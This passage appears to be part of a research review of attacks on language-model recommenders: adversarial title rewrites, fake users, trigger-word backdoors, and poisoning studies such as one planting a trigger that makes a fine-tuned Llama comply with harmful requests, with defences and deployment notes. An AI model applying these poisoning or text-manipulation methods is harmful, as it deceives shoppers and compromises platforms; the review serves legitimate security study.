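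Zhang and colleagues, whose fake-user results appeared earlier, trained RecFormer on clean data and then, without changing the model further, altered the titles of a random tenth of the items. Two of their methods used no information about the model. One added praise words such as "great" or "perfect" to the end of each title, and the other had GPT-3.5 make the title more attractive.

The other four methods search for a title that this particular model ranks higher. A program tries a small change, such as a synonym, checks whether the item appears in more users' lists, and keeps the changes that help most. It stops once exposure rises by five percentage points or no permitted changes are left. The table shows average exposure in top-50 lists on RecFormer after fine-tuning.

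| Change to the title | Sports | Beauty | Toys |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.26% | 0.43% | 0.43% |
| Praise words added | 0.22% | 0.39% | 0.41% |
| Rewritten by GPT-3.5 | 0.26% | 0.36% | 0.39% |
| Misspellings (DeepWordBug) | 0.84% | 1.35% | 1.27% |
| Punctuation (PuncAttack) | 0.93% | 1.27% | 1.21% |
| Synonyms (TextFooler) | 1.07% | 1.89% | 1.73% |
| Words that fit the context (BertAttack) | 1.11% | 1.95% | 1.38% |

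Replacing title words with synonyms increased the number of users whose lists included the average beauty target from about 97 to about 422, out of 22,363. The search changed three to five words per title and needed 87 to 116 queries per item. Ranking accuracy fell by only 1% to 3%. On MIND, the news dataset, synonyms raised exposure from 0.7% to 4.6%.

Each query apparently measured a candidate title on a random 10% of users, so the 116 queries in beauty used feedback from about 260,000 recommendation lists.

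Gains also varied widely between items. The mean gain in beauty was 1.5 points, so if no target lost exposure, fewer than a third can have gained the full five points. The exposure of one toy, "Little People Surprise Sounds Fun Park", rose from 1.1% to 7.0% when "People" became "Inhabitants". The new title is hardly more appealing to a customer, and the study did not measure whether the extra exposure would increase sales.

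Praise words lowered exposure in all three categories, by 5% to 16%, but the form of the praise may matter. In their 2026 survey, Wang and colleagues describe attacks that raise or lower a product's exposure by inserting whole sentences into its description, such as one calling it the most popular choice among customers.

Many sellers could not gain this much exposure at once. If a tenth of the beauty catalogue had an average exposure of 1.89%, those items would fill 46% of all the places in users' lists. Zhang and colleagues may have measured each target while its competitors kept their old titles, in which case the gains would shrink as more sellers copied the method.

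The other three models give only the average probability that a user will want an item. Synonyms raised it in every case:

| Model | Sports | Beauty | Toys |
|---|---|---|---|
| P5 | 35.1% to 42.8% | 8.2% to 25.0% | 26.1% to 52.5% |
| TALLRec | 4.0% to 10.9% | 5.7% to 17.2% | 55.5% to 71.0% |
| CoLLM | 57.8% to 65.6% | 22.5% to 38.7% | 38.4% to 57.6% |

The paper's detailed CoLLM table repeats the P5 results, so the CoLLM figures here come from the paper's comparison with fake-user attacks. On this measure, the gains from new titles are stronger evidence than the erratic changes caused by fake users. Without retraining, the competing items' probabilities barely change, so the target item rises relative to them.

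### Titles fitted to one model

Zhang and colleagues also tested the altered titles on models they had not been fitted to. Titles fitted to TALLRec raised CoLLM's probabilities in all three categories, for example from 21.6% to 27.3% in beauty, and titles fitted to CoLLM raised TALLRec's. Both models use LLaMA. On RecFormer, which uses Longformer, the same titles cut the targets' exposure by roughly 40% to 70%. Titles fitted to RecFormer lowered the probabilities on both LLaMA models.

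Zhang and colleagues conclude that altered titles transfer only between recommenders built on the same language model. Their evidence is a single such pair, TALLRec and CoLLM. These two also use nearly identical prompts, which could explain the transfer as well as the shared language model does.

Even so, an attacker can't rely on a title fitted to a freely available model. The attacker can instead query the platform's own recommender, as the title search does, or train an imitation of it. Oh, Verma and Kumar (2024), in *Adversarial Text Rewriting for Text-aware Recommender Systems*, trained an imitation to reproduce the recommender's scores, then fine-tuned a small language model to write descriptions that the imitation ranked highly. On UniSRec, this moved the average target from rank 552 to rank 457. With full access to the real model, the attack reached rank 395.

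### The same method with almost no effect

In *ID-Free Not Risk-Free*, Wang and colleagues tested TextFooler and several other text attacks on unpopular items. The table shows the hit ratio at 50 on RecFormer. There are no figures for the unaltered text, so the last row gives the exposure of an average item in each catalogue.

| Change to the text | Beauty | Instrument | Office |
|---|---|---|---|
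| Synonyms (TextFooler) | 0.12% | 0.18% | 0.12% |
| Another item's text, copied | 0.64% | 0.90% | 0.15% |
| Word changes guided by the recommender (the method of Zhang's team) | 2.94% | 0.96% | 0.44% |
| Rewriting optimised for rank (the method of Oh's team) | 5.88% | 3.45% | 0.76% |
| Rewriting in the manner of popular items | 7.42% | 5.44% | 1.25% |
| Average item | 0.54% | 0.06% | 0.02% |

The paper introduced the last method, TextSimu, in which several language-model agents rewrite a product's whole description to resemble those of popular items and include their typical keywords. The agents then check how often the recommender shows the product and revise the text. On the Beauty dataset, the average target was shown to about 1,035 of 13,952 users (7.4%), compared with about 17 for TextFooler. The attack does not depend on a powerful model, since a version using Gemma-2B, a small open-weight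 model, still reached 6.4% of users.

The rewritten text can also make false claims. In the paper's worked example, the rewrite calls an ordinary lavender soap "meticulously handcrafted" and adds a special milling process taken from the listing of a French soap. Wang and colleagues say the text keeps the core information of the original, but a customer would be reading about a different product.

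### Why the results differ

The best-tested explanation is that TextFooler needs guidance from the recommender. It was designed to mislead text classifiers, and Wang and colleagues apparently used it without feedback from the model under attack. In their table, the guided method achieved about 4 to 25 times the hit ratio of plain TextFooler in all 12 combinations of model and dataset. Its 2.94% on Beauty is fairly close to the 1.89% that Zhang and colleagues found with different beauty data. However, Wang and colleagues write that the guided method requires fake interactions, which the original does not. If they added any, its results in the table overstate the effect of the text changes.

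In a second test, Oh and colleagues changed descriptions only after training and picked their targets at random, as Zhang and colleagues did. But their three word-replacement methods selected words by their effect on a separate classifier that predicted from the text whether a rating would be high or low. The table shows the targets' average rank on Amazon books; a lower number is better for the seller.

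| Recommender | Original text | Word swaps without guidance | Rewritten by GPT-4 | Rewriting optimised for rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HybridMF | 543 | 512 to 547 | 579 | 366 |
| AMR | 549 | 551 to 552 | 543 | 497 |
| UniSRec | 552 | 547 to 554 | 523 | 395 |
| FDSA | 550 | 547 to 549 | 550 | 515 |

Unguided word swaps moved the targets by fewer than six places on three of the four models. On the fourth, HybridMF, one method raised the targets' share of top-20 places from 11% to 20%. Rewriting by GPT-4 without information about ranks helped the targets somewhat on UniSRec but hurt them on HybridMF. Oh and colleagues tested the two training steps of their own method separately. On HybridMF, teaching the language model the catalogue's style left the targets at rank 551, while teaching it to raise ranks brought them to 398. Fluent text and the catalogue's style were therefore not enough on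 their own to promote the targets reliably.

These ranks can't be compared with the exposures above. The targets were 1% of about 10,000 books but filled 9% to 11% of the top-20 places at the start, so the lists probably came from a sample of about 1,100 candidates.

The popularity of the targets explains at most part of the gap. Zhang and colleagues compared the 150 most popular items in each category with the 150 least popular. Synonyms raised exposure by 2.4 points for the popular beauty items and by 1.5 points for the unpopular ones, and the differences in sports and toys were smaller. But nobody has compared popular and unpopular targets on data as sparse as Wang and colleagues used.

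The timing of the text change may affect how well an attack works, but this is an inference, because none of these studies reports testing the same altered titles before and after retraining. Zhang and colleagues changed the text after training, while Wang and colleagues say that they put the altered text into the training data. During training, a model could learn that users do not choose the item with the strange new title and lower its score. A model that has finished training can't make this correction. Zhao and colleagues, who also altered titles before training, found that word swaps barely moved very unpopular items, but either the timing or the items' low popularity could explain this. Retraining doesn't cancel every text attack, since guided word changes and free rewriting both worked in Wang and colleagues' experiments.

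The choice of measure may make the disagreement look larger than it is. Zhang and colleagues emphasise relative gains, while Wang and colleagues report only the targets' exposure after the attack. If the Beauty targets started at 0.03%, their final 0.12%, which looks like failure, would be a fourfold rise. On Office, plain TextFooler's 0.12% is about five times an average item's exposure. Without the missing figures for unaltered text, we can't tell how much of that exposure came from the synonyms.

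Wang and colleagues offer a different explanation, that small changes are lost when the recommender encodes the text. Guided word changes succeeded in their own table, which counts against a strong version of this explanation. Free rewriting with TextSimu achieved 2.5 to 6 times as much as guided word changes on RecFormer, so the size of the change probably matters too. But TextSimu also imitates popular items and can add new claims, so the comparison doesn't show whether the extra gain came from these differences or from the larger rewrite.

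### Reliance on text

Wang and colleagues found that, on all three datasets, the TextSimu attack was most effective against RecFormer, followed by UniSRec, ZESRec and MoRec. They attribute this order to how heavily each model relies on text.

This is plausible, but they did not measure how much each model emphasizes text. None of the four models uses item IDs, so all of them depend on text to tell items apart. ZESRec was designed to work on a new platform without any training there, so it should come first if reliance on text means that interactions have little influence on an item's representation, but it came third of the four. The models also differ in their encoders and pretraining, and possibly in how often they show unpopular items before any manipulation. A better test would replace each model's text with noise, as Ye and colleagues did with hybrid recommenders, and check whether the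 models that lose the most accuracy are also the easiest to manipulate.

The comparison by Oh and colleagues supports the link more clearly because it includes FDSA, a model that combines ID vectors with text and relies heavily on the IDs. The rank-optimised descriptions improved the target items' average rank by only 36 places on FDSA, compared with 157 on UniSRec and 177 on HybridMF. Oh and colleagues attribute the smaller gain to FDSA's dependence on IDs, though they did not test this by removing the IDs. Together with the zero effect on a pure ID model, the result suggests that a rewrite helps less when a model's predictions depend more on IDs.

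Adding an ID does not guarantee protection, however. Unlike TALLRec, CoLLM receives ID vectors, yet synonyms raised CoLLM's probabilities by more percentage points than TALLRec's in all three categories. The relative increase was smaller for CoLLM in sports and beauty but larger in toys. The models started from very different probabilities, so these figures don't show which is more vulnerable.

A recommender's training can affect its robustness, as can its inputs. AMR learns from deliberately disturbed text features, so that small changes to them affect its predictions less. The rank-optimised descriptions improved its targets' average rank by 52 places, but the targets' share of top-20 places stayed at 9%. A platform could therefore make a text-based recommender more resistant to such attacks without giving up text.

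For generative recommenders, the effect of an edit depends on whether it changes the item's semantic ID. *Understanding Semantic IDs* (Li, 2026) encoded alternative descriptions of the same items. A search using these encodings still found the right item first in 99.57% of cases, but 38.4% of the exact codes changed. Rewording a description could therefore change a product's code while barely changing its meaning, and the recommender would then group the product with different items. Li did not test whether a seller could steer this change to gain exposure. If the platform keeps the code it first assigned, the edit has no effect on a model that reads only codes.

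### Edited descriptions in a retrieval system

Some recommenders first retrieve items whose descriptions match a user's profile and then have a language model choose among them. In *Stealthy LLM-Driven Data Poisoning Attacks Against Embedding-Based Retrieval-Augmented Recommender Systems*, Nazary, Deldjoo and colleagues (2025) changed about 10% of the words in film descriptions to promote obscure films or demote popular ones. They added emotional words, borrowed phrases from other films, or did both. The system then indexed the edited text with either an OpenAI encoder or an open one called Sentence Transformer.

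Nazary and colleagues' results are much less consistent than their conclusion that small edits can effectively push films up or down. With the OpenAI encoder, the edits improved the obscure films' average rank in eight of nine tests. The combined edits improved it from 7.0 to 4.7 in their best case. With Sentence Transformer, the films' rank worsened in eight of nine tests, for example from 21 to 33 at the retrieval stage.

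Edits meant to demote popular films moved them up in 16 of 18 tests and down in only two, by 0.15 and 0.04 places. The study doesn't report the targets' exposure, and if the averages include only films that made the list, an edit that brought more films into its lower places would look like a failure. On this evidence, editing descriptions changes the results of such a system, but an attacker who doesn't know the encoder can't predict whether a film will move up or down.

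### Correcting and detecting altered text

Zhang and colleagues tested a simple defence in which GPT-3.5 corrected spelling, grammar and wrongly substituted words before the title reached the recommender. On RecFormer without fine-tuning, where the attacks had raised exposure even more, this removed between 77% and 94% of the gain from misspellings and inserted punctuation. It removed only 3% to 35% of the gain from swapped words, because a synonym is usually spelled correctly and plausible in context. One attack changed "Smart Tablet" to "Canny Table" in a toy's title. GPT-3.5 changed this to "Canine Table", and exposure fell only from 7.7% to 7.6%, compared with 0.8% for the original title. The defence hardly changed ranking accuracy, so it does little harm to honest sellers.

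In *GuardAgent*, Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026) built a detector in which GPT-5 applies written rules and revises them after mistakes. They tested it on the six title attacks from Zhang and colleagues, using only altered titles that had succeeded in promoting an item. It caught 88% of these titles for Amazon musical instruments and 68% for Yelp businesses, and wrongly flagged 3% and 1% of genuine texts, respectively. Swapped words were the hardest to catch, especially on Yelp, where business names vary so much that an odd word doesn't stand out.

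A less compute-intensive filter, which flags text that is unusually hard for a language model to predict, caught only 2% of the altered titles on Amazon and 1% on Yelp. Measurements by Zhang and colleagues suggest that it missed so many because genuine product titles are often strings of brand names and sizes, which are also hard to predict. In sports, titles with swapped synonyms were slightly easier to predict on average than the originals.

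Detecting rewritten descriptions requires a different test. Wang and colleagues designed a detector against TextSimu that gives the first half of a description to a language model and compares the model's continuations with the real second half. A close match suggests that a machine wrote the text. The detector also checks whether replacing the second half changes how often the recommender shows the item. It found between 93% and 96% of the rewritten descriptions, and about 93% to 95% of the texts it flagged had been rewritten. The first check would be less reliable on a platform where honest sellers also write their listings with language models.

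On a real catalogue, where most text is genuine, a larger share of both detectors' alarms would be false. Suppose 100 of 10,000 listings contain an altered title. At the rates measured on Amazon, GuardAgent would catch 88 of them but also flag about 297 honest listings, so more than three quarters of its alarms would be false. Human reviewers would not easily judge the remaining cases either. Oh and colleagues asked five people to pick the most realistic of three descriptions for each of 20 products. The participants chose the rank-optimised version over the original and a GPT-2 version in 32 of 100 comparisons.

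## Whether pretrained knowledge dilutes or amplifies poisoned training data

An attacker who can alter the training data can change what a recommender learns. A language-model recommender, unlike an ID-based one, starts training with pretrained knowledge, which could protect it from false examples or help it learn them faster.

### Two hypotheses

According to the dilution hypothesis, pretraining increases the number of poisoned examples needed to shift a network's prediction by a given amount. The pretrained model has already learned from general text what an eyebrow pencil or a horror film is like, so data from a few fake customers adds little.

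Under the amplification hypothesis, a pretrained model learns a false association from fewer poisoned examples and extends it to related text. If a model can learn a new word from a few sentences, it might also learn from a few fake purchases that a certain phrase in a title marks a popular product. It would then rank every product with that phrase in its title higher.

A simple calculation shows what the disagreement is about. Give the model a belief between 0 and 1 about some association, and suppose each poisoned example moves it a fraction 0.05 of the remaining distance towards the attacker's value. After n examples, the share of the starting belief that is left is (1 − 0.05)ⁿ, which is 36% after 20 examples and under 1% after 100. The result depends heavily on the fraction:

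| Fraction moved per example | Left after 20 examples | Left after 100 examples | Examples needed to get halfway |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 82% | 37% | 69 |
| 0.05 | 36% | 0.6% | 14 |
| 0.20 | 1% | practically nothing | 4 |

The starting belief does not affect these shares. A model that starts with accurate knowledge of an item loses that knowledge at the same rate as another model loses a random initial guess. Pretraining therefore dilutes the poison only if it makes the steps smaller, and amplifies it only if it makes them larger. Either is possible. Many platforms train only small modules added to the language model, which limits how much their data can change its behavior. However, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) point out in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that larger language models can learn from fewer examples.

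Clean data can pull the belief back, but only if they bear on the same association. Suppose poisoned examples make up a share q of the examples that do, and each clean one moves the belief b towards 0 by the same fraction. The belief settles where the two pulls balance:

q(1 − b) = (1 − q)b, so b = q

Twenty poisoned examples mixed with 180 clean ones about the same association leave the belief near 0.1. If the association involves a trigger that no genuine title contains, every relevant example is poisoned and the belief approaches 1. Adding a million unrelated clean examples would not change this calculation.

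### Trigger words in item titles

In *Exploring Backdoor Attack and Defense for LLM-empowered Recommendations*, Ning, Fan and Li tested this case on TALLRec, as described earlier, and in more detail on LLaRA. LLaRA gives a language model the user's history and a list of candidate items, and the model predicts which candidate the user will choose next. The prompt contains item titles and ID vectors from a conventional recommender.

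To plant a trigger, the attacker adds it to the titles of several items and creates fake users who choose those items. The fake users' histories can be random or copied from real people. Poisoned examples made up 1% of LLaRA's training data. The researchers tried triggers made of a few characters, a word or a sentence, and placed them at the end of the title or at a random position. After training, they added the trigger to a randomly chosen candidate and checked whether LLaRA recommended it. The ranges in the table cover all triggers and positions.

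| Dataset | Item with trigger chosen, clean model | Item with trigger chosen, poisoned model | Correct item chosen without trigger, clean model | Correct item chosen without trigger, poisoned model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LastFM (music) | 0.8% to 7.4% | 98.4% to 100% | 47.5% | 46.7% to 52.1% |
| MovieLens-1M (films) | 0% to 1.1% | 95.7% to 100% | 41.1% | 43.2% to 47.4% |
| Steam (games) | 1.2% to 3.0% | 99.4% to 99.7% | 40.5% | 42.9% to 47.4% |

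These results probably involved few poisoned examples. The LastFM figures are multiples of about 1/122, so the test set apparently held 122 cases. If the data followed the common split of 80% for training and 10% for testing, the training set had about 1,000 examples, so poisoning 1% of it would take about ten. The same reasoning gives about eight poisoned examples for MovieLens and 95 for Steam.

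This fits both parts of the amplification hypothesis, because the model learned the association from few examples and applied it to items that had never carried the trigger in training. In the linear ID-based model described earlier, by contrast, fake interactions with one item have no effect on another. The ID vectors in LLaRA's prompt did not prevent the attack. The model mostly kept recommending the item with the trigger even when the researchers altered the users' histories, so the trigger also outweighed the evidence about the user's taste.

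But the experiment does not show that pretraining caused the effect, because it did not include a network trained from scratch on the same poisoned data. One of the triggers was the string "5v", which is unrelated to general knowledge of products, so the poison contradicted little of that knowledge. The main experiments also did not compare models of different sizes.

The success rates also overstate the commercial effect, because LLaRA chose from a list that already included the item. On a real platform, the seller's item would first have to get onto that list. Ning, Fan and Li imagine an insider, such as an engineer, who plants the trigger and sells it to retailers. Such an attack is hard to detect with ordinary accuracy tests.

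### How many poisoned examples a language model needs

In the largest test of whether clean data dilute a trigger, Souly and colleagues trained general language models with between 600 million and 13 billion weights from scratch. Each model trained on about 20 tokens (words or fragments of words) per weight, so the largest processed more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through this text. Each poisoned document contained an ordinary passage, then a trigger, then random gibberish. The attack succeeds if the model writes gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise.

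The attack worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, but not with 100. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest.

A larger model might learn from fewer examples while its larger training set diluted them, and these two effects could have offset each other in the results. To separate them, the team also trained the models with 600 million and 2 billion weights on half and on twice the usual amount of text. The number of poisoned documents still mattered far more than their share of the training data. The team trained 72 models in the experiment, with three runs for every combination of settings, so one lucky run can't explain the pattern.

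In a second experiment, Souly and colleagues started with a half-trained version of Pythia, an openly available model with 6.9 billion weights, and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. Poisoned examples made up 0.1% to 5% of the data, and the attack's success again depended mainly on how many of them the model had seen. Phrases that looked similar to the trigger rarely caused the switch.

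Pythia learned quickly and applied the trigger in new contexts, but it did not extend the behaviour to similar phrases. This complicates the hypothesis that pretrained knowledge amplifies poisoning. A phrase planted by a seller could promote any product that carries it, but might not help products with merely similar wording.

The third experiment comes closest to recommendation because the researchers poisoned the fine-tuning of a finished model. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to answer harmful requests only if the requests contained a trigger. Raising the number of harmless clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 had minimal effect on the attack's success. They found the same pattern when fine-tuning GPT-3.5-turbo through OpenAI's public service.

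The fine-tuning data also included harmful requests without the trigger, paired with refusals. There were as many of these as poisoned examples, but they did not cancel the attack. Such clean examples can teach a model that its response should depend on the trigger. A recommender's genuine data may do the same, because they contain thousands of ordinary titles that users did not choose.

None of these experiments varied only model size. Bowen and colleagues concluded in 2024 that larger models are more susceptible to poisoning. Citing that study, Souly and colleagues suggest that greater size may make the poison more effective and so offset any small dilution from the extra clean data.

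When the team trained the poisoned Pythia models for at least 1,700 further steps on clean text, the attack's success rate slowly fell. The speed depended on how they had mixed the poison into the data, but three tests were too few to identify a rule. A platform that keeps updating one model on new data might therefore lose a planted trigger over time, unless the attacker keeps supplying poison.

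### What carries over to recommendation

The result on triggers applies most directly to recommenders such as TALLRec and LLaRA, which are language models fine-tuned on examples written as text. If an attack on these models uses a rare word as its trigger, stating the amount of poisoned data as a share of the training set is misleading. If 250 examples are enough, they would be 2.5% of a training set of 10,000 and 0.00025% of one with 100 million. The number needed will differ for recommenders, because Souly and colleagues measured gibberish, a change of language and compliance with harmful requests, not product choices.

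The result does not apply to an attacker who wants to show one ordinary product to everyone. The clean data consists of ordinary users' histories, and each ends with an item the user actually chose, which competes with the target. The poisoned share therefore matters again, as in the calculation where b settles at q. *AlignPoison* avoided much of this competition by tying its target to one popular item, a narrower context with fewer competing genuine examples.

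Obscure items fall between these cases. An unusual title appears in few genuine interactions, so it can work like a rare trigger. But many recommenders get some contrary evidence about such an item, because they train on negative examples, which are randomly chosen items the user has not interacted with. In the Amazon sports data that Ding and colleagues used, sampling one negative example per interaction would include the average product about 16 times in every pass through the data. This applies to both ID-based and text-based recommenders, but text-based ones also have the protection described in the leverage argument, unless fine-tuning weakens it.

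So pretraining may protect a recommender against a false claim about a common type of product but not against a meaningless trigger. To test this, researchers would have to poison two copies of a recommender, one with a pretrained language model and one with the same network but random initial weights. They would need to try common titles, obscure titles and rare triggers, and check whether similar items also gained exposure. None of the recommender experiments described here did this.

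### Poisoned reviews and images

In *VENOMREC* (2026), Guan, Hao and colleagues poisoned VIP5, a recommender that combines text, images and users' histories. VIP5 is built on Google's language model T5. It keeps T5's weights frozen and trains small added modules on the platform's data.

The attackers controlled 0.1% of the users, or 39 accounts in the clothing data, 36 in sports and 19 in toys. They inserted an unpopular target item into these users' histories and submitted altered text and images for it. A program adjusted the text and image together so that their combined encoding moved closer to the encodings of bestsellers in the same category. The attackers knew which public encoders the platform used but could not see the recommender's weights.

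The table shows how often the target reached the top 20 under the full attack and under a simple one that adds the target to users' histories at random positions. Both attacks were run on T5-small, which has about 60 million weights, and T5-base, which has about 220 million. Without an attack, the rate was zero in every case.

| Dataset | Random positions, T5-small | Random positions, T5-base | Full attack, T5-small | Full attack, T5-base |
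|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clothing | 13.3% | 9.5% | 71.7% | 48.5% |
| Sports | 11.9% | 14.9% | 58.4% | 55.8% |
| Toys | 6.2% | 95.4% | 86.7% | 96.5% |

Guan and colleagues argue that combining text and images protects VIP5 against simple attacks, because an item's unaltered image can offset changes to its text, and unaltered text can offset changes to its image. In clothing, editing only the text with synonyms gave an exposure of 2.1%, and the best image-only attack gave 12.5%. Coordinated edits to both text and images remove this protection.

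Fake interactions alone still achieved more than a third of the full attack's exposure on the clothing data, although they hardly ever lifted the target into the top five. Placing the target alongside popular items in users' histories, with its text and image unchanged, gave an exposure of 26.7%. Altering the image raised this to 41.7%, altering the text as well raised it to 56.2%, and coordinating the two edits raised it to 71.7%.

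The results for the two model sizes favour neither hypothesis. Under the full attack, the larger model was less exposed on the clothing dataset, slightly less exposed on sports, and more exposed on toys. It also recommended less accurately on all three datasets, so the models differed in more than size.

The toys result is also odd because random positions worked almost as well as the full attack on T5-base but achieved little on T5-small. The main results apparently cover one target item per dataset, so an item that happened to be easy to promote could produce such a result. On T5-small, average exposure under the full attack fell from 71.7% for one clothing item to 29.0% when three were promoted at once and 13.0% when five were.

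The high exposures may also depend on how VIP5 ranked items. Before the attack, the T5-small version put the correct clothing item in the top 20 for 34% of users. That is unusually accurate for such sparse data and a catalogue of 23,033 items, so the model was probably ranking only a short list of candidates. In that case, the same attack would reach fewer users if the model ranked the target item against the whole catalogue.

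A comparison with DiffMM, a conventional multimodal recommender outside the T5 family, is the nearest thing to a control. The table shows how often the full attack brought the target into the top ten:

| Dataset | VIP5 with T5-small | DiffMM |
|---|---|---|
| Clothing | 26.0% | 36.6% |
| Sports | 17.5% | 66.7% |
| Toys | 62.3% | 71.4% |

DiffMM was the more vulnerable of the two on all three datasets. It was also more accurate before the attack, so low accuracy can't explain its vulnerability. A recommender therefore doesn't need a language model at its core to be vulnerable to this kind of poisoning. The comparison can't isolate the effect of pretraining, because DiffMM has a different structure and also uses item content.

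### RecFormer before and after fine-tuning

RecFormer can make zero-shot recommendations, meaning it can recommend items on a new platform before training on any of that platform's interactions. Zhang and colleagues applied the title searches described in the previous section to RecFormer both zero-shot and after fine-tuning. The table shows the relative gain in exposure, with the zero-shot figure first.

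| Change to the title | Sports | Beauty | Toys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misspellings | 427%, 220% | 365%, 212% | 264%, 196% |
| Punctuation | 303%, 257% | 261%, 194% | 183%, 183% |
| Synonyms | 448%, 312% | 520%, 337% | 409%, 303% |
| Words that fit the context | 386%, 326% | 490%, 351% | 216%, 222% |

The zero-shot model was easier to manipulate than the fine-tuned model in ten of the twelve cases, and the two were nearly tied in the others. Starting exposures were similar, so the absolute gains show the same pattern. In beauty, synonyms raised exposure by 2.4 percentage points before fine-tuning and 1.5 after. Rewriting by GPT-3.5, without feedback from the recommender, raised exposure in beauty by 27% on the zero-shot model but lowered it by 18% on the fine-tuned one.

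A plausible reason is that the model learned from real interactions which differences in wording matter to customers. Before fine-tuning, it had to rely on patterns from its earlier training, and the search could exploit any wording those patterns happened to favour.

This evidence concerns edited titles rather than poisoned training data, so it does not refute the dilution hypothesis. It does show that pretrained knowledge alone is a poor defence against text attacks. The zero-shot model also had more than general language knowledge, since RecFormer's developers had already trained it on recommendation data from other product categories.

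Fine-tuning also lets fake users influence the model, but in this study it reduced the gain from synonyms by more than fake users added. For toys, it cut that gain from 1.8 to 1.3 percentage points, while 1,000 fake accounts raised exposure in the fine-tuned model by only 0.06 points. A fake-user attack concentrated on one toy could change this result.

### Using a language model to find the poison

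A language model's knowledge can also help a platform identify fraudulent users. *LoRec* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2024), the defence described earlier, uses Llama 2 to judge each user's history. A small network learns to combine Llama's output with the recommender's own information about the user to produce a suspicion score. It trains on artificial bandwagon accounts, equal in number to 10% of the platform's users. As training proceeds, users with above-average scores lose influence over the recommender and the others gain some.

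The main tests used a version of SASRec that represents items by their text. Each attack added one fake user for every 100 real users to promote five very unpopular items, none of which had reached a top-50 list before the attack. The table shows these items' exposure after a random attack and after the DP attack, which uses optimisation to design its fake users.

| Dataset | Attack | No defence | Llama's judgement alone | Full LoRec |
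|---|---|---|---|---|
| Games | Random | 0.889% | 0.303% | 0.068% |
| Games | DP | 0.458% | 0.319% | 0.103% |
| Arts | Random | 5.646% | 1.338% | 0.576% |
| Arts | DP | 1.978% | 0.790% | 0.440% |
| MIND (news) | Random | 0.215% | 0.044% | 0.005% |
| MIND (news) | DP | 0.099% | 0.051% | 0.004% |

The results without a defence are further evidence that using text does not make a recommender immune to ordinary fake users. In the arts data, random fake profiles raised the target items' exposure from zero to 5.6%, about 70 times that of an average item, so the knowledge in the text encodings did not dilute the fake interactions enough to stop the attack.

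The LoRec defence worked much better. In games, the random attack put the average target item in the recommendation lists of about 550 of 61,521 users without a defence and about 40 with LoRec. LoRec also reduced the effect of the DP attack, although the only examples of fraud in its training were bandwagon accounts. In their 2026 survey, Wang and colleagues attribute this ability to recognise unfamiliar attacks to a language model's general knowledge. On MIND, LoRec left ordinary recommendation accuracy almost unchanged.

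LoRec reduces how much the recommender trains on fake users, which a platform can also do with an ID-based recommender. This differs from resistance, where the recommender trains on fake users but its predictions hardly change. LoRec also gives attackers a new target, because they can try to make their accounts look genuine to the language model. The tests of LoRec did not include fake customers simulated by a language model, such as those in AgentSA.

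The tests on LLaRA show the same difference between resistance and detection. Ning, Fan and Li added an instruction to the poisoned model's prompt to pay attention to altered titles, but the trigger still worked in at least about 95% of cases. The model still had its pretrained knowledge, but the instruction did not make it use that knowledge against the trigger.

P-Scanner, a separate language model, removes suspicious items from the candidate list before LLaRA chooses. It worked better after the researchers fine-tuned it to recognise altered titles, using Netflix titles containing artificial triggers. Without fine-tuning, it flagged so many genuine titles that recommendations became much worse.

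P-Scanner's success depended on the trigger. When the trigger was at the end of the title, the detector cut the attack's success rate to zero for short strings of characters and to 4–9% for sentences. For single-word triggers, the attack still succeeded in 25–52% of cases.

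## What attackers can do on real platforms, and at what cost

The experiments gave attackers abilities that a real seller may not have. In some, the attacker tested about a hundred versions of a title on a tenth of all users. In others, the attacker saw a fifth of all interactions or controlled accounts equal to 2% or 5% of the user base. Real recommenders also differ from research models, and their operators try to stop manipulation.

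### Language-model recommenders in service

By mid-2025, the Chinese short-video company Kuaishou was using its generative recommender OneRec for about a quarter of requests in its main apps, according to *OneRec Technical Report* (2025). OneRec's main network learned from viewing data rather than starting as a language model, but a pretrained model for text and images encodes each video. *RecoGEM* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes software that now runs more than ten families of generative recommenders at Kuaishou, in apps with hundreds of millions of users.

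Other platforms start from a pretrained language model. The shopping site Taobao uses one based on Alibaba's Qwen3-14B for its homepage feed (*RecGPT-V3 Technical Report*, 2026). YouTube adapts a language model to pick candidate videos (He, Heldt and colleagues, *PLUM*, 2025), and Snapchat has a similar system (Collins, Ren and colleagues, *LLM-Based Generative Retrieval for Snapchat Content Recommendation*, 2026). LinkedIn tested a version of Meta's Llama 3 that selects posts from outside a member's network (Ramanujam, Alonso and colleagues, *Large Scale Retrieval for the LinkedIn Feed using Causal Language Models*, 2025). Netflix compared a language-model ranker called GenRec with its production ranker in a large test on real users and found statistically significant gains (Li, Houthooft and colleagues, *GenRec*, 2026).

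Most of these language models pick candidates, and a separate model decides their final order. This is how the systems at LinkedIn, YouTube, Snapchat and Taobao work. LinkedIn's model picks up to 2,000 candidates from hundreds of millions of posts. *An Industrial-Scale Sequential Recommender for LinkedIn Feed Ranking* (2026) reports that LinkedIn also tried a language model that read every feature of a post as text and ranked the posts itself, but it never beat the existing model online.

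In such a pipeline, an attack on the language model only gets an item onto the shortlist. RecFormer ranked the whole catalogue in the experiments, so the results probably overstate what the same attack would achieve at LinkedIn or YouTube.

### Who writes the text

Sellers can attack through text only if the recommender reads text that they write.

| Recommender | Text about an item | Who supplies it |
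|---|---|---|
| RecGPT-V3 (Taobao) | Titles and attributes | The seller |
| PLUM (YouTube) | Titles, descriptions, speech transcripts | Mostly the uploader |
| LinkedIn's retrieval model | The post, its author's profile, like and view counts | The author and other members |
| OneRec (Kuaishou) | Captions, tags, speech and on-screen text, combined with images | The uploader |
| Snapchat's retrieval model | A description of the video | Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model |
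| GenRec (Netflix) | Titles, genres, synopses | Netflix |

On Taobao, YouTube and LinkedIn, anyone who posts an item can attempt a text attack for free. On Kuaishou, the caption is one of several inputs, so changing it alone should have less effect. A Snapchat uploader would have to alter the video itself so that Gemini described it differently. Outsiders can't edit Netflix's synopses, so they would need fake accounts, each of which normally requires a paid subscription.

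Ramanujam and colleagues withheld the exact marker strings used in the prompts for LinkedIn's system to discourage prompt injection, in which an attacker writes text that a language model treats as instructions. The system also shows only posts that LinkedIn's trust classifiers have approved.

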